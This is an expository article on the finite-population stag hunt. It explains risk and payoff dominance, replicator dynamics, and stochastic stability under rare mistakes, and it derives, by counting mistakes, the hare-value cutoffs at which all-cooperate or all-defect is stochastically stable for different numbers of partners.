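# Stochastic stability of cooperation and defection in the finite-population stag hunt with mistakes

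## What is the stag hunt, and why can a population settle on either outcome?

The stag hunt is a two-player game about trust in which each player chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a joint venture that yields a large reward only if both join it and a smaller reward that anyone can collect alone. Economists use the game to study failures of coordination, and some philosophers treat it as a simple model of the social contract. Evolutionary game theory studies whole populations rather than pairs of careful reasoners. Many individuals play the game repeatedly, and the strategy that earns more gradually spreads. Such a population can end with everyone cooperating or with everyone acting alone. Either outcome lasts once the population has reached it, and the better one does not always prevail.

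The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which speculates about how early humans got their first crude idea of mutual commitment. A group sets out to catch a deer, and every man understands that he must keep his post. But if a hare passes within reach, he goes after it, and once he has caught it he cares little that his companions have lost their prey. Rousseau's explanation is that "looking ahead was nothing to them".

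The story comes without numbers. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, asks what a hare and a share of the deer are worth, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays, and whether two hunters might chase the same hare. He turns the story into a game by assuming that each hunter can only hunt deer or hunt hare, that the chance of catching a hare does not depend on anyone else, and that nobody can catch a deer alone. Other situations have the same structure. Skyrms gives David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, add the decision to take one's goods to a market, which is worth the trip only if others come to trade.

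*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) describes the two-player stag hunt with a single parameter, a, the value of a hare. Two players who hunt stag together get 1 each, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. Anyone who hunts hare gets a, which is between 0 and 1. A player who hunts stag is a cooperator (C), and a player who hunts hare is a defector (D).

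| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 1 | 0 |
| Defect (D) | a | a |

We can fix two of the payoffs at 1 and 0 because adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which choice earns more. Skyrms's example, with 4 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, therefore has a = 0.75. In *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (Miękisz, 2018), two hunters split a stag worth 10 and a hare is worth 3, so a = 0.6. The value of a must lie between 0 and 1 because everyone would hunt hares if a hare were worth more than 1, and nobody would if it were worth less than 0.

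### Two equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. If both players cooperate, a player who switches gets a instead of 1, a loss of 1 − a. If both defect, a player who switches gets 0 instead of a, a loss of a. Both combinations are therefore Nash equilibria, and they are strict because a player who switches alone always does worse. Game theorists have devised many tests for ruling out implausible equilibria, but van Damme and Carlsson point out that strict equilibria pass all the established ones, so those tests rule out neither outcome of the stag hunt.

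In the version of the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma that Hauert and Miękisz use, a cooperator gives up c to provide the partner with a larger benefit b, and a defector does neither. A player gains c by defecting whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would do better by cooperating and getting b − c each. A defector also benefits when the partner cooperates. In the stag hunt, however, a hare is worth a whether or not the partner stays at the post, and a hunter whose partner stays does better by staying too. A hunter therefore leaves out of doubt about the partner, not to exploit them.

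Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. After every round, the same pair plays again with probability 0.6, so they play 2.5 rounds on average. Skyrms allows only two strategies: always defect, or "Trigger", which cooperates until the partner defects and never cooperates again. Against Trigger, playing Trigger earns an average of 5 over the whole encounter, and always defecting earns 4.5. Against a constant defector, Trigger earns 1.5 and always defecting earns 2.5. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself, which makes the repeated game a stag hunt.

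### Which equilibrium is better, and which is safer

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced two standard ways to compare equilibria like these. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives everyone a higher payoff than the other. Mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields a, so cooperation is payoff-dominant for every permitted value of a.

A sensible player would not necessarily cooperate. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. The two cannot communicate. Adding $90,000 to every payoff and dividing by $100,000 gives a stag hunt with a = 0.9. Both players accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but many people would still hesitate to accept.

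The risk-dominant choice is the one that earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. A cooperator earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 1/2, while a defector earns a. Cooperation is therefore risk-dominant when a < 1/2 and defection when a > 1/2; at exactly 1/2 neither is. Harsanyi and Selten's comparison of losses gives the same answer. They multiply the two players' losses from switching alone at each equilibrium and favour the equilibrium with the larger product, which is (1 − a)² for cooperation and a² for defection.

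Van Damme and Carlsson reach the same cutoff without assuming from the start that the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. In their version, each hunter judges the value of the hare with a small private error and switches from stag to hare at some reading between 0 and 1. A hunter whose reading falls exactly on that point has no reason to think the partner's reading is higher rather than lower, so the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and hunting stag has an expected value of 1/2. The hunter can be indifferent only if the hare is also worth 1/2. The argument holds however small the errors are, but both hunters must be estimating the same quantity. Van Damme and Carlsson show that if each hunter instead comes across a valuable hare independently and rarely, cooperation can remain an equilibrium even when stag hunting takes so much effort that its net reward is small.

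For a > 1/2 the two criteria select different equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in their 1988 book, though they knew the justification was open to question. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) abandoned that priority and used the strength of each player's incentives to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge.

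### From two players to a very large population

All of this concerns what two reasoning players ought to do. Rousseau's hunters did not reason that far, and an evolutionary model does not need them to. The standard one is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. It describes the share x of a population that uses a strategy, and makes that share grow at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the population's average payoff. Strategies that beat the average spread and the others shrink. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note that treating x as a smoothly changing quantity requires either an infinitely large population or an average over many populations. The spreading itself can be biological, through offspring, or cultural. Hauert and Miękisz obtain the same equation from players who compare their payoff with that of a randomly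 chosen other and copy it at a rate that rises in proportion to the difference. With only two strategies, whose average payoffs are f_C and f_D, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

In the stag hunt both payoffs are easy to find. Let x be the share of cooperators and let everyone meet partners at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, earning 1, and a defector with probability 1 − x, earning nothing, so f_C = x. A defector earns f_D = a regardless. Hence

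dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a).

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, where everyone defects (all-D), at x = 1, where everyone cooperates (all-C), and at x* = a, where the two strategies earn the same payoff. Between 0 and 1, both x and 1 − x are positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of x − a. Above a, cooperators earn more than defectors and become more common, which raises their payoff further. Below a, they earn less and become rarer, which lowers their payoff further.

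The equilibrium at x* = a is therefore unstable, and no real population could stay there. Close to it, a deviation of size d in either direction grows at the rate a(1 − a)d. The two uniform states are stable because a few cooperators in an all-D population disappear at a rate close to a, and a few defectors in an all-C population disappear at a rate close to 1 − a. These rates equal the losses from a lone switch that made the two equilibria strict.

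Since x* repels and the two ends attract, a population that starts with a share of cooperators above a ends at all-C, and one that starts below a ends at all-D. The set of starting points that lead to an end state is that state's basin of attraction. All-D has a basin of length a and all-C one of length 1 − a, so cooperation has the larger basin precisely when a < 1/2, which is also the condition for its risk dominance. The two conditions agree because a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect is equivalent to a random member of a population with x = 1/2, and that population moves towards the strategy that earns more against such a partner.

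Suppose hunting hare yields a = 0.3. In a population with 40 percent cooperators, a cooperator earns 0.4 on average and a defector earns 0.3, so cooperation spreads until nobody defects. With 20 percent cooperators, a cooperator earns only 0.2 and a defector still earns 0.3, so cooperation dies out. Cooperation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant here, and 70 percent of the range of starting mixes leads to it, but a population of defectors still stays as it is.

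When a = 0.6, the hare value in Miękisz's example, the population with 40 percent cooperators goes to all-D instead of all-C, because a cooperator earns 0.4 and a defector earns 0.6. Cooperation takes over only if more than 60 percent of the population starts out cooperating, although everyone would be better off at all-C, earning 1 instead of 0.6. In Miękisz's units the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 3), which has the same turning point and runs five times as fast. The threshold is slightly higher in Skyrms's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where Trigger and constant defection earn the same when two thirds of the population plays Trigger.

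The length of a basin equals the probability of reaching its outcome only if every starting mix is equally likely, and the model doesn't specify where populations start. The model does predict that the outcome depends on history, and laboratory evidence supports this. Skyrms reports that when groups of subjects play a stag hunt repeatedly with random partners, those that start in the basin of stag hunting almost always converge on it, while hare hunters take over the groups that start in the other basin. He also notes that stag is the most common choice in the first round, so people do not arrive with a habit of playing the risk-dominant strategy.

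### What the equation leaves undecided

The deterministic account is harder to accept over periods longer than a laboratory session, because it gives a population no way to leave either uniform state. Skyrms describes this problem in terms of the social contract. If everyone hunts hare, the population returns to hunting hare after any small disturbance, because hare hunting also earns the most in every nearby state. The same is true under every deterministic rule under which strategies that do better than average become more common. Yet people did at some point start hunting together, and cooperative arrangements have also broken down.

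Real populations, unlike the model, are finite, and their members make mistakes. Szabó and Fáth (2007) observe in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that random fluctuations cancel out when the population is infinitely large and everyone can meet everyone else. In a band of twenty hunters, they need not cancel. Several hunters may try for a stag in the same season through error or curiosity, and if enough do, stag hunting becomes the better choice and the rest have reason to follow. A run of errors can likewise lead an all-C population to defect. Given enough time, both shifts will happen repeatedly, and the starting mix will no longer affect which strategy prevails.

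The replicator equation has two stable states, but it does not show which one a finite population that makes mistakes will mostly occupy, because it includes neither population size nor the frequency of mistakes. The state with the larger basin of attraction is a natural guess, and Skyrms, with a = 0.75, concludes that a large population with rare mistakes will spend almost all its time hunting hare. The guess holds in general only if that state is always the stochastically stable one, meaning the one where the population still spends a positive share of its time as mistakes become vanishingly rare. Which states are stochastically stable depends on details the equation averages away, such as how many partners each hunter meets and whose success each hunter copies.

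## What does it mean for a state to be stochastically stable when players make mistakes?

Hauert and Miękisz model a finite population of N players who hunt in rounds, learn by copying one another, and make mistakes. Each round has four steps.

1. A random network links every player to exactly k others, its partners. The network lasts for one round, and the next round starts with a new one.
2. Each player plays the stag hunt once with every partner, using the same strategy each time. A cooperator earns 1 for each partner who also cooperates. A defector earns ka, whoever its partners are.
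3. A random player, the focal player, compares its payoff with that of a model player, which it picks at random from its partners.
4. If the two use different strategies, the focal player takes the better earner's strategy with probability 1 − ε and the worse earner's with probability ε.

The model player is one of the focal player's partners, so the two have always played each other and are matched rivals. Hauert and Miękisz also examine unmatched rivals, where the focal player picks its model from the whole population, whether or not they have played. In both versions, the network changes every round, which keeps cooperators from forming lasting clusters.

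The size of the payoff difference does not matter in step 4. Under the copying rule that leads to the replicator equation, a player is more likely to switch when the rival earns much more. Here a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 3. If the focal player earned f and a rival with the other strategy earned g, the focal player adopts the rival's strategy with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)Θ(g − f),

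where Θ is 1 when g − f is positive and 0 when it is negative. The model also has a biological reading, in which the fitter player's offspring replaces the less fit player, except in a share ε of cases.

With these four steps alone, the population would eventually stop changing. Once everyone uses the same strategy, every focal player compares itself with someone who does the same thing, so even an error in the comparison changes nothing. All-C and all-D would be absorbing states, which a population can enter but never leave. Hauert and Miękisz therefore also let a player switch spontaneously to the opposite strategy, and they use the same probability ε for both kinds of mistake.

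### Copying instead of calculating

The players never calculate which strategy is best. Suppose there are 20 players, five of whom cooperate, and each has four partners and a hare value of 0.3. A defector earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so a cooperator needs at least two cooperating partners to do better. When a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, one of the cooperator's partners is that defector. The other three are drawn at random from the remaining 18 players, four of whom cooperate. The probability that at least two of the three cooperate, so that the cooperator earns more than the defector, is 88/816, or about 11 percent.

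A defector who meets such a lucky cooperator will usually start hunting stag. This is not a mistake in the model's sense, because the cooperator did earn more. But a player who calculated a best reply in this population would keep hunting hare, since switching to stag would give an expected payoff of only 4 × 5/19, or about 1.05.

Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, distinguishes imitative rules, under which players observe someone else and may copy them, from direct rules, under which they evaluate every strategy themselves. Direct rules require more information. As Szabó and Fáth explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a player who chooses a best reply must know all the available options and how the others are distributed over the strategies. A hunter in Hauert and Miękisz's model only has to see what one partner did and how much that partner earned. But copying cannot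 bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more, so the model also needs spontaneous switches.

### The number of cooperators as a Markov chain

Because partners are new every round, the next round depends only on how many players cooperate now. This number, z, can take N + 1 values, from 0 (all-D) to N (all-C), and changes by at most one at a time. The process is a Markov chain, meaning that its next step depends only on its present state. If the network stayed fixed, one would have to track each player's strategy separately, and 20 players would have more than a million possible states instead of 21.

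Let r be the probability that, when a cooperator and a defector compare payoffs, the cooperator has earned more. It depends on z, and in the example it is 0.11. Leaving aside ties and spontaneous switches, the probabilities that z rises or falls by one are

up: [z(N − z)/(N(N − 1))] × [r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε],

down: [z(N − z)/(N(N − 1))] × [(1 − r)(1 − ε) + rε].

The first bracket is the probability that the focal player has one particular strategy and its model has the other. With five cooperators among 20 players, it is 75/380, or about 0.20. For a very small ε, the number of cooperators rises in about 2 percent of rounds, falls in about 18 percent, and stays the same in the other 80 percent.

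Both probabilities stay positive when ε is zero, so random matching alone can take this population to either uniform state. Miękisz points out that random matching allows the two basins of attraction to overlap. Under the replicator equation, a population with 25 percent cooperators and a hare value of 0.3 would go to all-D, whereas here all-D is more likely but not certain.

When ε is positive, a population can get from any state to any other, so the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a list of probabilities μ(0), μ(1), …, μ(N) that stays the same from one round to the next. Sandholm interprets μ(z) in two ways, as the probability of finding z cooperators at some very distant time and as the share of time a single population spends with z cooperators over a long enough period. Neither depends on where the population started.

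### Foster and Young's definition

The stationary distribution depends on ε, and nobody knows exactly how often hunters make mistakes. One way to get an answer that does not depend on the exact rate is to let ε shrink towards zero and see where the probability ends up. This is what Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, proposed in a paper that shares its title with Sandholm's later survey. A state z is stochastically stable if

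lim μ(z) > 0 as ε → 0, with N fixed.

The share of time that the population spends in any other state goes to zero.

Setting ε to zero from the start would not show which state is stochastically stable, because without mistakes all-C and all-D are both permanent. A population that starts at all-C with probability 0.3 and at all-D with probability 0.7 keeps those probabilities forever. The same is true of any other split, so the chain has infinitely many stationary distributions. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, shows for a closely related family of models that the stationary distributions for positive ε converge to a single one of these as ε goes to zero. Even very rare mistakes therefore determine which of the two states is selected.

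Foster and Young introduced stochastic stability because biologists' usual test, the evolutionarily stable strategy, does not capture long-run stability under continuing random shocks. A strategy passes that test if a small group of mutants cannot invade a population that uses it. Stag and hare both pass, so the test does not distinguish between them. It considers only a single small disturbance, whereas a real population may suffer a new one before recovering from the last. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, also study recurring mutations and find that these drastically reduce the set of equilibria.

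Some game theorists had already tested for implausible equilibria by checking whether an equilibrium would survive if players feared that others might make mistakes. Blume observes that players only imagine those mistakes, while the mistakes in an evolutionary model are real shocks that can move a population from one equilibrium to another.

### From trees to counting mistakes

Finding a stationary distribution normally means solving one equation for each state. The mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell, who studied systems under small random disturbances, found a formula that makes the limit much easier to see. Pick a state x and draw one arrow out of every other state, so that following the arrows always leads to x. Such a drawing is called an x-tree. Multiply the transition probabilities along its arrows, add up these products over all possible x-trees, and call the sum q(x). Then

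μ(x) = q(x) / Σ q(y),

where the sum runs over all states y.

In a chain that only moves one step up or down, each state x has exactly one tree, because every arrow must point towards x. The smallest example has two players who are each other's only partner, so its states are 0, 1 and 2 cooperators. Leaving either uniform state takes a spontaneous switch by mistake, whose probability shrinks in proportion to ε. In the middle state the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns a, so the next change is normally to all-D, and a move to all-C takes another mistake.

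| State x | Arrows in its tree | Size of q(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all-D) | 2 → 1, 1 → 0 | order ε |
| 1 (mixed) | 0 → 1, 2 → 1 | order ε² |
| 2 (all-C) | 0 → 1, 1 → 2 | order ε² |

As ε shrinks, q(0) becomes far larger than the other two, and μ(0) goes to 1, so two hunters who only copy each other end up hunting hare, no matter how little a hare is worth.

With more players, the tree of all-C is the whole path from 0 up to N, and the tree of all-D is the whole path back. Many steps on these paths need no mistake, because a sufficiently lucky matching lets the growing strategy win the comparison. Their probabilities do not vanish with ε. The other steps each contribute a factor of order ε. The size of q(all-C) therefore depends on how many mistakes it takes to get from all-D to all-C, and the size of q(all-D) on how many it takes to get back. The smallest number of mistakes that can move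 the population from one uniform state to the other is the mistake count for that direction. If m is the count from all-D to all-C and n is the count from all-C to all-D, then

μ(all-D) / μ(all-C) is of order εⁿ / εᵐ = εⁿ⁻ᵐ.

When m is smaller than n, this ratio goes to zero, so all-C has all the long-run probability in the limit. In general, the uniform state that takes fewer mistakes to reach than to leave is the only stochastically stable one. Mixed states in the stag hunt are not stochastically stable because a tree rooted at a mixed state contains a path out of all-C and another out of all-D, which together always need more mistakes than the easier of the two crossings between all-C and all-D.

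Blume's version of the argument makes the rule intuitive by considering only the moments when the population is uniform. The process then has two states, all-C and all-D, and the ratio of the time spent in them equals the ratio of the probabilities of crossing into them. If crossing from all-D to all-C is a thousand times as likely as crossing back, the population spends a thousand times as long at all-C. This holds even if both crossings are extremely rare, because only their ratio matters.

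If each player has four partners and the hare value is 0.2, it takes two mistakes to leave all-D and four to leave all-C. A defector always earns 0.8, which is 0.2 from each partner. Starting from all-D, one mistake creates a lone cooperator, who earns nothing, and a second mistake creates another. If these two become partners, each earns 1 and does better than the defectors, so cooperation can spread without further mistakes. Starting from all-C, a cooperator earns less than 0.8 only if all four of its partners defect, which requires four mistakes.

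The ratio of time at all-D to time at all-C is therefore of order ε⁴/ε² = ε², so reducing the mistake rate from 0.01 to 0.001 makes it about a hundred times smaller. The ratio also contains a factor that depends on N, k and a, which the rule does not give. When the two counts are equal, as they are over a range of hare values, the ratio approaches a positive constant as ε approaches zero. Both uniform states are then stochastically stable, and this factor alone determines how the population divides its time between them.

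### What the definition leaves out

The rule is simple because it covers only the case where ε is extremely small for a given N. Hauert and Miękisz assume that ε is far below 1/N, so that mistakes are rarer than comparisons between the two types even when one type is almost gone. In a population of 100 with one defector, only 2 percent of rounds pair the defector with a cooperator as focal and model player. If mistakes were that common, new defectors would appear as fast as comparisons could remove old ones.

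A rough calculation shows that the share of time the population spends exactly at all-C depends heavily on the product εN. Suppose the population is near all-C and stray defectors almost always lose their comparisons. A new defector appears with probability ε per round, and each existing one becomes the focal player with probability 1/N and then switches back. These flows balance when there are εN defectors on average. Hauert and Miękisz's simulations use N = 100 and ε = 0.001, which gives an average of 0.1 defectors, so the population is exactly at all-C about 90 percent of the time. With 10,000 players and the same mistake rate, there are about ten defectors at any moment, and the population is almost never exactly at all-C, although nearly everyone cooperates. Miękisz uses the term ensemble stability for such cases, where the long-run probability is concentrated on a uniform state and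 the states close to it.

Mistakes must also be rarer than the chance matchings that the rule leaves out of its count. In the example with a hare value of 0.2, cooperation can spread without further mistakes once there are two cooperators. But among 100 players, the probability that a defector compares itself with one of them in a round when the two are partners is only 6/9,900, about 0.0006. At a mistake rate of 0.001, a switch by mistake is more likely than this step. Mistake counts correctly describe the limit as the mistake rate goes to zero, but at realistic mistake rates the frequency of the necessary matchings can matter as much as the number of mistakes.

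The stochastically stable state may also depend on N, because the definition holds N fixed. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* (Miękisz) analyses a model in which players pair off once per round and those who revise adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff. For a hare value of 0.9, the only stochastically stable state is all-D in populations of fewer than 11 and all-C in sufficiently large ones. But if the mistake rate stays fixed at any low value while the population keeps growing, most players eventually hunt hare again. Which result applies to a real population therefore depends on both its size and its mistake rate.

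Sandholm gives numbers for a similar conflict in a game where it pays to do the opposite of one's partner. In equilibrium, two thirds of the population use one of the two strategies. With a population of 100 and a mistake rate of one in 100,000, the most likely state is close to that mixture, and the population is in the uniform state, where everyone uses the same strategy, only about 5 percent of the time. When the mistake rate falls to one in ten million, that share rises to 83 percent. All the probability goes to the uniform state if the mistake rate goes to zero first, but to the mixture if the population grows first. Sandholm thinks the large-population limit is more relevant in economic settings, where mistakes may not be especially rare, and leaves the question open for biology. Hauert and Miękisz had trouble confirming stochastic stability in their simulations and conclude that letting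 mistakes vanish is a "fickle" procedure that may not be of much use to modellers.

The definition also contains no information about time. If every change in the population became a thousand times rarer, the stationary distribution would be the same. A population that starts in the state that is not stochastically stable will eventually leave it, but Szabó and Fáth warn that this can take a very long time when mistakes are rare or the population is large.

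## At which hare values does all-cooperate or all-defect become stable?

If each player has an odd number of partners, k, there is a single cutoff for the hare value, (k − 1)/(2k). All-C is the only stochastically stable state below it, and all-D is the only one above it. If k is even, there are two cutoffs, 1/2 − 1/k and 1/2. All-C is the only stochastically stable state below the lower cutoff, all-D is the only one above the upper cutoff, and both are stochastically stable in between. For example, players with four partners end up cooperating if a hare is worth less than a quarter of one hunter's share of the stag, and defecting if it is worth more than half.

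Hauert and Miękisz state the result for matched rivals as their Theorem 1, in a more compressed form. All-C is stochastically stable if

a < max over i = 1, …, k of min{(i − 1)/k, 1 − i/k},

and all-D is stochastically stable if

a > min over i = 1, …, k of max{(i − 1)/k, 1 − i/k}.

For k = 4, the theorem's two fractions are 0 and 3/4 at i = 1, 1/4 and 1/2 at i = 2, 1/2 and 1/4 at i = 3, and 3/4 and 0 at i = 4. The smaller fractions are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, so the condition for all-C is a < 1/4. The larger fractions are 3/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4, so the condition for all-D is a > 1/2.

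In this theorem, "stable" must mean "the only stable state", because all-C is also stable at some hare values above 1/4. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, call such a state uniquely stochastically stable, because its long-run probability goes to 1 as mistakes vanish.

Counting mistakes shows more clearly than the formulas why the cutoffs lie where they do, and it requires only the payoffs of a few players.

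### How many mistakes it takes to leave all-D

A defector always earns ka, so a comparison between a cooperator and a defector depends only on how many of the cooperator's partners cooperate. Suppose that i players cooperate, where i ≤ k. A cooperator is not its own partner, so it has at most i − 1 cooperating partners. In the matching most favourable to cooperation, one cooperator is matched with all the other cooperators, and its remaining partners are defectors, including the one it is compared with. That cooperator earns i − 1.

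If i − 1 is greater than ka, a defector who compares itself with this lucky cooperator will switch to stag unless it makes a mistake, so the number of cooperators can rise to i + 1 without a mistake. If i − 1 is less than ka, every cooperator earns less than every defector under any matching, and the number of cooperators can rise only through a mistake.

A successful cooperator needs more than ka cooperating partners, which means at least ⌊ka⌋ + 1, where ⌊ka⌋ is ka rounded down. Cooperation can therefore spread without mistakes once there are ⌊ka⌋ + 2 cooperators, counting the successful one. The population reaches that number one cooperator at a time, and each step takes one mistake. The first mistake is a spontaneous switch, while later ones can also come from players who copy a cooperator that earned less.

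Once enough players cooperate, cooperation can spread without further mistakes, provided that a cooperator can still earn more than a defecting rival. A cooperator who meets that rival has at most k − 1 cooperating partners, so this requires k − 1 > ka, or a < 1 − 1/k. If a hare is worth more than that, cooperators lose every comparison, and all N steps from all-D to all-C need a mistake.

The mistake count for leaving all-D is therefore

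- ⌊ka⌋ + 2 if a < 1 − 1/k,
- N if a > 1 − 1/k.

This holds as long as ka is not a whole number. If it is, a cooperator and a defector can earn the same, and the outcome depends on what players do in a tie.

### How many mistakes it takes to leave all-C

Now suppose that nearly everyone cooperates and j players defect. A defector's payoff is fixed, so defection can spread only if some cooperator does badly. The matching that most favours defection gives one cooperator all j defectors as partners, so that cooperator earns only k − j. Each of these defectors earns more than the cooperator if ka > k − j.

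When ka is not a whole number, that inequality first holds at j = k − ⌊ka⌋. With fewer defectors, even the unluckiest cooperator earns more than any defector, so defection can spread only by mistake. Once there are k − ⌊ka⌋ defectors, some matching always gives a cooperator a lower payoff than a defector, so defection can spread without further mistakes until no cooperators remain. Leaving all-C therefore takes k − ⌊ka⌋ mistakes.

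Spreading cooperation takes one more mistake than spreading defection, even when a hare is worth exactly what a hunter can expect from a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. With five partners and a = 1/2, a defector earns 2.5. A cooperator earns more than that when three of its partners cooperate, which requires four cooperators. It earns less when only two of its partners cooperate, which requires three defectors. Cooperation needs the extra mistake because the successful cooperator must itself appear by mistake, whereas the cooperator who does badly was there from the start. This is why the cutoff for five partners is 2/5 and not 1/2.

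### Four partners

With k = 4, a defector earns 4a. For a = 0.2 the formulas give two mistakes and four, as in the earlier example.

At a = 0.3, moving from all-defect to all-cooperate takes three mistakes, and so does moving back. A defector earns 1.2. Starting from all-defect, two cooperators who become partners earn only 1 each, so a third has to appear by mistake. One of the three may then have both others as partners and earn 2, more than a defector. Starting from all-cooperate, a cooperator with two defecting partners still earns 2, but one with three defecting partners earns 1, less than a defector.

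At a hare value of 0.6, a defector earns 2.4. A cooperator needs at least three cooperating partners to earn more, so leaving all-D takes four mistakes. Leaving all-C takes only two, because a cooperator with two defecting partners earns 2, less than a defector.

At a = 0.8, a defector earns 3.2. A cooperator with a defecting partner has at most three cooperating partners, so it earns at most 3 and never beats the defector. A single mistaken defector in an all-C population therefore always beats each of its partners, while cooperators can spread only by mistake, no matter how many there are.

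| Hare value | A defector earns | Mistakes to leave all-D | Mistakes to leave all-C | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | less than 1 | 2 | 4 | all-C |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 | all-C and all-D |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 2 to 3 | 4 | 2 | all-D |
| 3/4 to 1 | 3 to 4 | N | 1 | all-D |

The counts change only when 4a passes a whole number, because a cooperator's payoff is always a whole number. Raising the hare value from 0.26 to 0.49 changes neither count, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 reduces all-C's long-run probability to zero in the limit. The table agrees with the steps Hauert and Miękisz work out for k = 4, where a single defector can gain ground if a > 3/4, two defectors if a > 1/2 and three if a > 1/4. In their simulations with 100 matched rivals, cooperation is the only stable outcome for a < 1/4 and defection the only one for a > 1/2.

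### From the two counts to the theorem

The counts explain the minimum and maximum in Theorem 1. Suppose that for some i between 1 and k, the hare value is smaller than both (i − 1)/k and 1 − i/k. Multiplying by k, the conditions are

- i − 1 > ka, so a group of i cooperators can spread without further mistakes;
- k − i > ka, so a group of i defectors cannot, even with the matching that suits it best.

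Leaving all-D then takes at most i mistakes and leaving all-C takes at least i + 1, so all-C is the only stochastically stable state. Such an i exists if a is below the maximum over i of the smaller of the two fractions. For all-D, both inequalities are reversed, so i cooperators cannot spread without mistakes, while i defectors can.

For example, with five partners and a = 0.3, i = 3 works. Three cooperators can spread because one of them may earn 2, which is more than a defector's 1.5, but three defectors cannot spread because even a cooperator who meets all three earns 2.

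Miękisz outlines a proof by Robson and Vega-Redondo that uses the same technique for a model in which players pair off once per round. They look for a group size at which cooperators can take over if the pairings happen to favor them, while the same number of defectors always fails, even if every defector is paired with a cooperator.

Comparing the counts directly gives the simple cutoffs. As long as a < 1 − 1/k, all-C is the only stable state if

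⌊ka⌋ + 2 < k − ⌊ka⌋, or ⌊ka⌋ < k/2 − 1,

and all-D is if the inequality is reversed. The two counts always add up to k + 2. For odd k this sum is odd, so one count has to be larger than the other. For even k the population can need (k + 2)/2 mistakes in each direction, and it does when ⌊ka⌋ = k/2 − 1, which means that ka lies between k/2 − 1 and k/2. Dividing by k gives the tied range, from 1/2 − 1/k to 1/2. For odd k the counts change places when ka passes (k − 1)/2, so the cutoff is (k − 1)/(2k).

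If the hare value a is larger than 1 − 1/k, it takes N mistakes to leave all-D but only one to leave all-C, so all-D is stable. This case never moves the cutoffs when k ≥ 2, because 1 − 1/k is then at least 1/2. With a single partner, 1 − 1/k is zero, so all-D is the only stable state at every hare value.

| Partners k | All-C is the only stable state if a is below | All-D is the only stable state if a is above | Width of the tied range |
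|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0 | none |
| 2 | never | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | none |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | none |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| 99 | 49/99 ≈ 0.495 | 49/99 ≈ 0.495 | none |

All-C is not stable at a hare value above 1/2, however many partners a player meets each round. The hunters in Miękisz's (a = 0.6) and Skyrms's (a = 0.75) examples would therefore end up hunting hare in this model.

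When the hare value a is below 1/2, which state is stable can depend on the number of partners. At a = 0.35, all-D is stable with one partner and is the only stable state with three. Both states are stable with two, four or six partners, and all-C is the only stable state with five, or with seven or more. Adding a partner can therefore make cooperation less secure. With three partners, all-C is the only stable state for every hare value up to 1/3, but with four, only up to 1/4. The range of hare values where all-C is the only stable state is the same with ten partners as with five.

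The alternation between odd and even k fades as k grows, because the tied range has width 1/k. The larger effect of adding partners is sharper selection. Away from the cutoffs, the numbers of mistakes needed to leave the two states differ by roughly k(1 − 2a). At a = 0.35, leaving all-D takes three mistakes with five partners, five with ten and 36 with 99, while leaving all-C takes four, seven and 65. The ratio of time at all-D to time at all-C is therefore of order ε with five partners, ε² with ten and ε²⁹ with 99. But both states are much harder to leave when players have many partners, since 36 mistakes in close succession are far less likely than three.

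### Why population size does not matter

For a below 1 − 1/k, neither count depends on N, because players compare themselves with one other person, whose payoff depends only on that person's k partners. The cutoffs hold for every population in which the network is possible, which requires N to be at least k + 1 and Nk to be even.

The smallest example for k = 4 has five players with four partners each. Everyone meets everyone, so chance plays no part in the payoffs. At a = 0.3, defectors earn 1.2 each. Three cooperators earn more than that, at 2 each, and two cooperators earn less, at 1 each. Without mistakes, a population with three or more cooperators goes to all-C and any other goes to all-D. Leaving either uniform state takes three mistakes.

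In a population of 100 with the same k and a, the mistake counts are also three and three, but chance matters a great deal. From any state with 3 to 97 cooperators, the population can reach either all-C or all-D without a mistake, because the necessary matchings all have positive probability. The mistake counts show only where this region begins and ends, not which uniform state the population is more likely to reach from inside it.

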